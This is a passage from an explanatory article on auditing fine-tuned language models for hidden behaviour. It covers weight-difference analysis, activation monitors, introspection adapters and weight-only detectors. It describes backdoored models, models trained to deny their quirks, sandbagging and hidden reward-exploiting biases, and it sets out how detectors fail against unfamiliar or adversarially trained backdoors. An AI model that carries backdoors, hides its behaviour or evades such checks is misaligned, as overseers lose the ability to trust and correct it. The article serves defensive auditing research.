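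Two other papers found such shifts. In *SafeTune* (2026), models refused less often after being fine-tuned for a single pass through the training data. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open language model, and found that safety changed from one stage of training to the next. According to the paper, a released model can also become more or less safe with no change to its weights, when someone runs it in a different mode.

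An old audit can show an auditor where to look in a fine-tuned successor, but it isn't enough to approve the successor for use. Outsiders may not know whether a new model was fine-tuned from the old one. For example, only Anthropic knows whether it built Opus 5.5 from Opus 5 or from scratch.

### Subtracting the old weights

If the new version is a fine-tuned copy, the auditor can save most of the work by inspecting only what changed:

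$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}}$

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$W_{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.6 & 0.92 \\ 0.8 & 3.06 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.08 \\ 0.8 & 0.06 \end{pmatrix}$

All four weights are different, which might suggest four separate changes. A singular value decomposition splits the difference into simpler pieces:

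$\Delta W = 1 \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1 \cdot \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$

Each piece consists of a size (the singular value), a column and a row. The row shows which inputs the new version treats differently, and the column shows what it adds to the output for those inputs. Here, the first piece adds 0.6 to one output and 0.8 to the other whenever the first input is 1. The second piece is a tenth the size, and dropping it would lose only 1% of the change, measured by squared weights.

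In a real model, the rows and columns have thousands of entries, but the change to a matrix may consist of only a few pieces. A rank-16 adapter changes each matrix by at most 16 pieces. A program can easily do the subtraction, even with a trillion weights.

### Alarms on the strongest changes

Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor on this idea. They decomposed $\Delta W$ for the two matrices in each layer that write to the model's running list of activations, and kept the 20 strongest output directions (the columns in the example above) from each matrix. If fine-tuning has planted a backdoor, the model should write one of these directions when the trigger appears.

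The monitor then watches the new model at work. For every token it measures how closely the activations line up with each direction, and it remembers the highest and lowest values so far. When a conversation sets a new record in either direction, the monitor raises an alarm and widens the range. Ordinary conversations set records too, but less and less often. The newest of $n$ ordinary conversations has at most a $2/n$ chance of setting a record on any one direction, so with $t$ directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about

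$\dfrac{2t}{n}$

A model with 32 layers has 40 × 32 = 1,280 directions, so this formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 conversations.

The researchers tested the monitor on language models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present:

| How the backdoor got into the model | Triggered uses caught | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, five kinds of trigger | 100% for four kinds, 67% for one | 0.2% to 0.4% |
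| Fine-tuning of all weights, three kinds | 100% for two kinds, 93% for one | about 0.6% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |

A plausible cause of the weak result is that the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which turn up in ordinary conversations and had already widened the normal range. Detection was much better with different words. On the five models with poisoned feedback, a competing method that uses only inputs and outputs caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered uses at a 2% false-alarm rate.

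The monitor can also block an attack by removing the suspicious direction from the activations, much as Astra's edit with $\alpha = 1$ stopped columns from pushing towards looping. But the monitor can detect a trigger only once someone has used it. It can therefore help protect a model already in use, but a company deciding whether to release the model would need another method.

Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they took the ten conversations with the highest values and the ten with the lowest, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what they had in common. Qwen had 26 directions connected with emoji, while the other two models had one and two. In a test with suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for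 Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and about one in a thousand of the examples the researchers sampled involved writing Midjourney prompts.

The auditor found these behaviours in widely used models without being told what to look for. The behaviours are fairly harmless, however, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method can find only those that occur in the million conversations, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody typed.

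The method revealed more about models that developers had trained to unlearn something. One such model had been trained to lose its knowledge of dangerous biology. The researchers recovered 77% of its original performance on that subject by adjusting its activations along the changed directions. Comparing a model with its old version can therefore expose a safety measure that only hides knowledge.

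### Keeping only the strongest piece

Some models have learned both a bad behaviour and a habit of denying it. If the behaviour makes up the strongest piece of $\Delta W$ and the denial a weaker one, an auditor could delete the weaker pieces and ask the model about the behaviour again.

Researchers tried to identify the planted behaviours that developers had trained the 56 AuditBench models to hide. They cut every adapter matrix down to its strongest component, asked each trimmed model 15 general questions about its quirks, and gave the answers to GPT-5, which could make ten guesses at the behaviour. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents that describe the behaviour, but only 18% to 38% for models trained on conversations that demonstrate it.

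This may be because a model can admit only what it can put into words. Before they were trained to deny it, models taught from documents confessed 59% of the time when asked, while those taught from conversations confessed 10.5% of the time. Removing the denial can't make a model confess if it didn't confess before that training. The adapters trained on conversations also had changes spread over more pieces, so each piece would hold less of the behaviour.

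Another model had learned 52 related biases instead of one behaviour. The investigator identified none of the biases with one piece per matrix, and three of them with three pieces. An auditor doesn't know in advance how many behaviours a model has learned, so it can't know how many pieces to keep. Nobody has confirmed that behaviour and denial occupy separate pieces.

### Turning a change into words

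An auditor would prefer to find a trigger without running the new version. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the weight change $\Delta W$ in a model's early layers acts on each token in its vocabulary. If the model has learned to respond to a trigger word, $\Delta W$ should act most strongly on that word.

The raw ranking was nearly useless. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever it teaches. Khilar therefore compared each token's score, $s$, with its scores in about five clean fine-tunes of the same base:

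$z = \dfrac{s - \text{average clean score}}{\text{standard deviation of clean scores}}$

The method ranked a piece of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. One trigger, "Quartz ledger:", made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested, and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the test triggers, and the method had to pass over harmless decoy phrases that also appeared in training.

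Goworek and colleagues never saw Astra find a trigger, so this is a notable result for such a simple calculation. But the models are small and the task is artificial. Restoring the old value of every weight the method reads still left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the method finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind it. It also fails against an attacker who trains the model to suppress the statistic.

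In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried to name the behaviour instead of the trigger. They took the strongest output directions of $\Delta W$ in Qwen3.5-4B and translated them into words. Later layers transform whatever an earlier layer writes, so they multiplied each direction by a matrix that approximates those layers' combined effect. For a model that had secretly learned to bring up whales, "whale" should then rank near the top of the resulting list. The best version of the method put a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. A real auditor wouldn't know the right word in advance and would have to recognise it in the list.

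Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. The method had found a phrase that the model saw often in training, and an auditor would still have to test whether the phrase affects the model's behavior. Without such controls, a method that only detects fine-tuning can be mistaken for one that detects backdoors.

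Auditors can look for changes in a model's outputs as well as its weights. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each possible next token on ordinary text. On models with hidden biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests, this approach did as well as any other on backdoors that weren't designed to evade it.

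### Models that describe their own changes

Lists of words still need interpreting. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to get a description from the changed model itself. They call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning, and it works like this:

1. Start with a base model and fine-tune thousands of copies, each with a known change. In the main experiment, each copy learned to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when a message began with a secret code.
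2. Train one additional adapter that works with all the copies. With the adapter attached, each copy should answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
3. Attach the adapter to a copy that played no part in its training, and ask the same question.

Goel and colleagues used 4,660 copies for training and 100 for testing. On Qwen3-4B, a judge gave the answers an average of 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. The average was 1.21 when they asked without the adapter and 1.38 when they put 20 varied questions to the model. The adapter didn't need the secret code, and it worked nearly as well when the researchers replaced the code with an invisible character.

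When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the three-digit code that acted as the trigger, it failed in all 100 cases on each of five models. They suggest that a network can recognise a code without storing it in a form it can output, just as a computer can check a password against a scrambled copy. The method also didn't carry over from one kind of question to another. An adapter trained to name topics scored 1.25 at summarising news that a model had learned, while an adapter trained on news scored 4.22.

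Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got more general results with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training. Some of their copies gave bad advice while playing a role, followed odd rules or made mistakes on purpose. They also trained the adapter to give accurate reports rather than invented ones.

On AuditBench, an investigating agent succeeded 59% of the time with this adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best tool that inspects the model's internals. The adapter also helped with nine models that answer harmful requests in a cipher. For seven of them, its output described the loss of refusals at least once, but it never mentioned the cipher. Another model was trained to exploit 52 biases in the program that scores its answers. Its responses revealed 16 of these biases with the adapter and two without it, but never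 identified a high score as the aim that connected them.

In both of these studies, the researchers planted the behaviours they looked for. Yoshida and colleagues instead studied the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning, which most developers are more likely to face. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, measured how each differed from its base on 1,523 safety prompts, and trained adapters to report the shifts. The adapters could also report shifts in models and risk categories they had not been trained on. Developers could use the adapters as a cheap first check before a full set of safety tests, which is expensive to repeat for every version.

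### Why a self-description needs checking

An adapter of this kind makes the target produce a claim about itself, which is weaker evidence than an outside auditor's. If an auditor reports a changed direction, others can repeat the calculation, but they have to test the model to check a statement such as "I give worse answers on purpose."

Shenoy and colleagues report many false alarms, especially when the model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on. The adapter then tends to describe one of those behaviours anyway. In a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 33.0% of replies from two models that sandbagged contained a claim of sandbagging or something similar, compared with 15.8% of replies from models that didn't. If one model in a hundred sandbags, a single such reply would raise the probability that a model is sandbagging from 1% to only about 2%.

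It's also unclear whether the model is reading its weights in any sense. Shenoy and colleagues found that very small adapters work fairly well, which suggests that the information is already in the activations and takes little to elicit. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their method interprets weights or activations, and warn that the adapter may interfere with the change it's supposed to describe. Either way, the model has to run, which gives up the main safety advantage of inspecting a stored file.

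Costs differ too. An adapter is cheap to use on thousands of fine-tuned versions, but its developers first have to train hundreds or thousands of example models from the same base. When the base changes, they have to start again. The other methods need less preparation:

| Method | Needed besides the old and new weights | Runs the new version? | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Raghunathan | ordinary conversations | yes | alarms, or summaries of topics |
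| Keeping the strongest piece | a few questions | yes, in trimmed form | possible admissions |
| Khilar | about five clean fine-tunes | no | a likely piece of the trigger |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | a matrix for each layer, fitted once to the base | no | ranked lists of words |
| Goel and colleagues, Shenoy and colleagues | hundreds or thousands of example models | yes | a description in sentences |

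### Faults in the original

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones removes everything the two versions share, including faults. In the nine-number adder, a weight of −5 spoils the sum when the first input exceeds the second by more than 8. If an update only raises the output bias from 0 to 1, $\Delta W$ contains a single 1 and eight zeros, so an auditor who saw only $\Delta W$ would not learn about the −5.

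An update can also activate a fault that was already in the old weights. Suppose it moves the second hidden unit's bias from −8 to −2. The difference is again one number, 6, which doesn't look dangerous by itself. But the second unit now switches on whenever the first input exceeds the second by more than 2. For 5 and 1, the hidden units give 6 and 2, and the output is 6 − 10 = −4 instead of 6. The network used to add all 81 pairs of small numbers correctly, and now it gets 21 of them wrong. To understand the change, the auditor has to examine the old weights it interacts with.

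Self-description has a similar weakness. Shenoy and colleagues tested adapters on two behaviours that were already in the base model when they trained the adapter. Replies mentioned these behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours were added later. The adapters still helped, since replies never mentioned these behaviours without one.

So comparing versions works best when someone has already audited the first one thoroughly. After that, the auditor should compare each new version with the last one that had a full audit, as well as with its immediate predecessor. The differences add up:

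$(W_3 - W_2) + (W_2 - W_1) = W_3 - W_1$

Ten small updates might each look harmless when their total doesn't.

Sometimes there is no old version to subtract, because the developer published only the finished model or trained it from scratch. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the weights instead of the difference, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes only a model's last layer, which shows groups of words the model most readily produces. In Gemma-2-2B, the dominant group was old English spellings with the long s. The method can reveal unpleasant vocabulary, but not when the model would use it.

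*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a suspected behaviour by training between 3% and 25% of a model's weights towards it and counting the steps this takes. A model that already has the tendency learns the behaviour in fewer steps than one that doesn't. The auditor doesn't need an earlier version of the model, but it does need to know which behaviour to suspect and to have another model or behaviour for comparison.

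### New models as auditors

New model versions also improve the auditors, as the rapid gains in reading game networks showed. An agent that compares versions can be reused on each new model with few changes. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), for example, gives an agent the base model, the fine-tuned model and the training data, and has it give a risk rating from 0 to 10. A developer can replace the agent's model with a stronger one on the day it becomes available.

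The stronger model can also re-inspect old checkpoints, because the weights in a stored file don't change. If it finds a fault that earlier auditors missed, every later version fine-tuned from that file may have the same fault.

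## Whether weights reveal behaviour that was hidden on purpose

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to pass every test that doesn't include the trigger. Reading the weights would be especially useful here because the auditor wouldn't have to guess the trigger. But the attacker also has a reason to keep the backdoor's traces in the weights faint.

### Two poisoned language models

Goworek and colleagues tested this on small language models that they had poisoned by training them to write gibberish whenever the word SUDO appeared in angle brackets. The models used the open OLMo 3 design and had 190 million weights. The researchers poisoned one model by mixing poisoned examples in throughout training, and another by giving the clean model a little extra training on poisoned examples.

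Astra received the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as plain text, and was told that one of the two was poisoned. It could read and write files but not run code. It identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poisoning happened during training, and in 7 of 10 when it happened afterwards. Random guessing would get all 10 right about 0.1% of the time and at least 7 right 17% of the time. Goworek and colleagues don't regard the 7-of-10 result as good evidence that Astra can do better than chance.

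In all ten runs with the first model, Astra relied on the input weights of a few rare special tokens. These weights looked trained only in the poisoned model. Astra concluded that the tokens were the trigger, but the model had probably only learned to write them as part of the gibberish.

A harmless model could show the same trace if its training text happened to contain the tokens. Astra would also have found the trace harder to notice without a clean model for comparison.

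For the model that was poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the token that ends a text and concluded, again wrongly, that the model had learned to stop early. Astra recognised the two files as "related checkpoints" but could rarely determine which came later, although that would have been enough to identify the poisoned one.

Even when an auditor chooses correctly, a wrong explanation can undo the benefit. For example, a company told that its model might stop early would test for that, find nothing, and perhaps release the model.

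Qwen3.8-27B also did well on the easier task, so the trace was probably easy to spot. But Qwen3.8-27B did no better than guessing on the model poisoned afterwards.

### Malicious and backdoored adapters

The Turing team also trained four adapters that each gave Qwen3.5-0.8B a different personality. One harmless adapter made the model talk as if to a child, and the other made it gloomy and reluctant to help, like Marvin the Paranoid Android. The two malicious adapters made it lie all the time or try to scam the user. The auditor received the base model with one harmless and one malicious adapter, and had to say which was malicious.

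Astra was right in 23 of 32 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well only 1% of the time, but the 32 cases weren't independent, because two malicious and two harmless adapters make only four different pairs. Astra never worked out that one malicious adapter made the model lie and the other made it run a scam. It mainly noted that harmless adapters tend to be largest in the later attention layers and change the model's language, which is a generalisation about harmless adapters rather than a finding about the malicious one.

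In the last test, one adapter was harmless and the other had a backdoor that made the model either insert malicious links or refuse all requests when a keyword appeared. Astra identified the backdoored adapter in 13 of 32 attempts at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one. It did not name the keyword or the behaviour in any of the 64 attempts.

| What the researchers planted | Astra | Chance of guessing at least as well as Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
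|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish on a keyword, mixed into training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 23 of 28 finished runs |
| Gibberish on a keyword, added afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% | 8 of 21 finished runs |
| Malicious personality in an adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% | 14 of 32 |
| Backdoor in an adapter | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | 89% and 43% | no better than chance |

Astra did better than chance on lying personalities, which affect nearly every answer. It did no better than chance on backdoored adapters, which most need an auditor because they can behave normally until the keyword appears.

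The weights may still have contained usable evidence. Khilar found part of the trigger in small models without running them, by comparing a fine-tuned model with several clean ones. The Turing team denied Astra the tools for such a calculation. Network size is also only part of the difficulty. In the radiotherapy tests by Nusrat and Nusrat, Opus 5.5 found only one of three hidden triggers, although the networks had just 433 weights and it knew the rules they were supposed to follow.

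### Detectors that need only a few statistics

People who share adapters on sites such as Hugging Face need a check that is fast enough for thousands of files. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers. They looked at a single layer and took five statistics from the changes to each of its four attention matrices. One of these is concentration,

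$E = \dfrac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_r}$

where the $\sigma$ values are the singular values of the change, largest first. If a change consists of two pieces with sizes 1 and 0.1, $E$ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Two equal pieces would give 0.5. The researchers expected backdoors to have high concentration because "when you see this word, give that reply" is a simple rule, which a few strong pieces can hold.

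For each of three model families, the researchers trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Like the classifier by Huster and colleagues, it turned a weighted sum into a probability. It made no mistakes in any family when tested on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones. But the poisoned adapters in the training and test sets used the same two triggers, a rare token and the phrase "Important update:".

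The weights sometimes revealed the planted reply as well. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues studied Llama adapters that had learned to write "HACKED", and translated the strongest direction of the weight change into a ranked list of words. A word like "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, but was usually missing from the top 20 when 1% were poisoned.

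*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, on adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, using only measures of the size of the changes. Yet in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' tests, measures of size were the weakest of the five statistics, with an average AUROC between 0.57 and 0.65. Both results can be correct if the two groups made their adapters differently. An auditor who doesn't know how an attacker trained an adapter can't tell which statistic to trust.

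When a hidden behaviour is the main thing an adapter has learned, simple calculations on its weights can identify the behaviour rather than only raise suspicion. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a way to find adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material. An image adapter's strongest singular directions reflect the subject it was trained on, and the method could recover this subject even when a trigger concealed it. Investigators can therefore screen files without generating images. A backdoor in a language model may account for a much smaller part of the weight change if the model also had a lot of ordinary fine-tuning.

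### Backdoors missing from the training data

A classifier of this type learns a weight $v_i$ for each statistic from the examples it has seen. If a backdoor changes the statistics by amounts $d_i$, the detector's score before conversion to a probability changes by

$v_1 d_1 + v_2 d_2 + \dots + v_n d_n$

Training makes this sum large for the backdoors in the examples. For another kind of backdoor, the sum can be zero, and the detector misses it. The sum can also be negative, and then the backdoor makes the adapter look safer.

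Huster and colleagues' detector failed in this way in the TrojAI round with unfamiliar triggers, where its AUROC was 0.52. Its probabilities were also worse than answering "50%" every time, which scores 0.69 on a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, where lower is better. The detector scored 1.14, which means that it was often confident and wrong. An auditor could not have told from the probabilities that the detector was unreliable in this round.

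One competing method in the same round scored 0.93 using trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew. But it takes far more computation than weight analysis, and the number of possible texts makes such a search impractical for today's large language models.

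Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, measured how much adapter detectors depend on having seen a backdoor before. Their own detector calculates statistics for every attention head in every layer. They trained it on adapters for Llama-2 7B with many backdoors and settings, then left out one kind at a time:

| Adapters tested | AUROC when the training data included this kind | AUROC when it didn't |
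|---|---|---|
| Trigger is a writing style | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trigger is a sentence structure | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| "Alpaca" set of toxic backdoors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Adapters made with AdaLoRA | 1.00 | 0.26 |

AdaLoRA adjusts the rank of each matrix while training an adapter. This probably changes the singular values the detector relies on, which would explain why it ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones in about 74% of pairs. Reversing the rankings would have helped, but an auditor would have no way to know that.

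Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which had an average AUROC of 0.48 on unfamiliar backdoors. This comparison is a little unfair because the test used a version with five numbers per adapter instead of 20, on a collection that includes changes to only two of the four attention matrices. But that version scored only 0.41, 0.45 and 0.64 on three of the four kinds of backdoor even when it had trained on the same kind, so unfamiliar triggers can't be the only reason it did badly.

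When Pitzalis and colleagues trained the better detector on three of these four kinds and tested it on the fourth, it still scored between 0.91 and 0.99. Backdoors therefore share something that a classifier can learn. But nobody has tested this detector against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Ten backdoored models in ten thousand

In most of these tests, about half of the models are backdoored. The share is probably much smaller on a public site, so a detector with the same error rates would have a larger proportion of false alarms among its alarms there.

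Take the detector from *Weight Oracles*, which caught 94% of one kind of backdoor and flagged 20% of clean networks. Suppose it performs equally well on 10,000 shared models, of which 10 have a backdoor. (Its real targets were toy networks, and nobody knows the true number of backdoored models.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9.4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Sound | 1,998 | 7,992 | 9,990 |
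| Total | 2,007.4 | 7,992.6 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

$\dfrac{9.4}{2{,}007.4} \approx 0.5\%$

or about 1 in 214. Before the test it was 1 in 1,000, so the alarm is informative, but a site that deleted every flagged model would remove about 2,000 sound ones to get rid of nine.

The detector could still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely. It narrows 10,000 models down to about 2,000 that include nearly all the backdoored ones. If a closer examination took an hour per model, examining those 2,000 would take one person about a year of full-time work. The examination would also need to be able to confirm a backdoor, and Astra's explanations in the Turing tests would have led the examiner to look for the wrong thing.

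For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 9 of the 9,990 sound models, or roughly 1 in 1,000. Even a perfect score on a small test can't establish that. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms on 50 clean adapters per family. But a detector with a false-alarm rate of $p$ gets through 50 clean adapters without a mistake with probability

$(1 - p)^{50}$

which is still 5% when $p$ is 5.8%. At that rate, it would flag about 580 of the sound models. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 clean adapters and no false alarms.

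### What no efficient inspector can find

Better statistics or a cleverer auditor might improve these figures, but neither would help with some backdoors, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves. The paper considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company is dishonest and keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the model approves it. The bank wants to find out whether the model has such a backdoor.

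Let $D$ be any test the bank might use, with an output of 1 for "suspicious". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient $D$, the difference

$\left|\Pr[D(\text{backdoored}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\text{clean}) = 1]\right|$

is so small that it is practically zero. For the detector with 94% detection and 20% false alarms, the difference is 0.74. "Efficient" means that the time the test takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. This includes any AI auditor that runs in such a time, however capable it is.

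Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the inspector can see and which models they cover:

| | What the inspector has | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| First result | the ability to send inputs and see outputs | any classifier |
| Second result | the complete weights and the training data | two specific types |

Under the first result, an inspector with only query access can't find any input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. The result leaves open whether an inspector with the weights could do better, so it supports the case for giving auditors more than query access.

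Only the second result limits weight inspection. It covers a 2007 learning method called random Fourier features and a type of network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, both much simpler than a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other popular training methods, so their summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than what they prove about an inspector who has the weights.

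Both results also rest on unproven assumptions that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of assumption to keep messages secret. If someone found such an algorithm, the guarantee would no longer hold.

Where the second result applies, no efficient check can reliably clear a model or reliably detect a backdoor, because it will pass clean and backdoored models almost equally often. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is a serious obstacle to certifying that a classifier can withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. An auditor can still prove things about particular networks. For example, Astra and Opus 5.5 proved that the bricks have no effect on a Breakout-playing network that Astra had written.

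One alternative is to check how the company trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways a company could prove that it followed an agreed training procedure. This works if the customer specifies the procedure and buys only computing power. It is much harder if the customer also relies on the company's expertise, as users of commercial language models do.

### Poisoned data and ordinary faults

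The proof assumes the attacker controls the training process. An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data has less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted this way are likely to remain detectable. The Turing team planted its backdoors through training examples, so the theorem doesn't explain why Astra failed to find the triggers.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on the attacker. If a backdoor enters a model only through labels on poisoned examples that show which inputs should trigger it, the model must have learned the trigger condition from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples and access to the model and training procedure could repeat the training and learn the condition too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a condition that is too hard for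 such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this result.

The result is of limited help to an auditor because it concerns working out what triggers a known backdoor, not detecting whether a model has one. The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model has none. A defender might get such examples by investigating an attack, and they would make it possible to recognise new triggers as well as block the ones already used.

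Faults can also arise without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call some of these "natural Trojans". For example, a network trained on images where most cows stand on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Someone who discovers this can exploit it like a planted trigger.

The theorem gives no reason to think such faults are undetectable, since nobody designed them to be, but it doesn't show that they are easy to find either. Its definition of undetectability compares a backdoored model with an honestly trained one. Here honest training produced the fault, so there may be no clean model to compare against. The auditor has to decide what the network should be doing and look for departures from that. Reese and colleagues report that some TrojAI methods can also help find and fix these faults.
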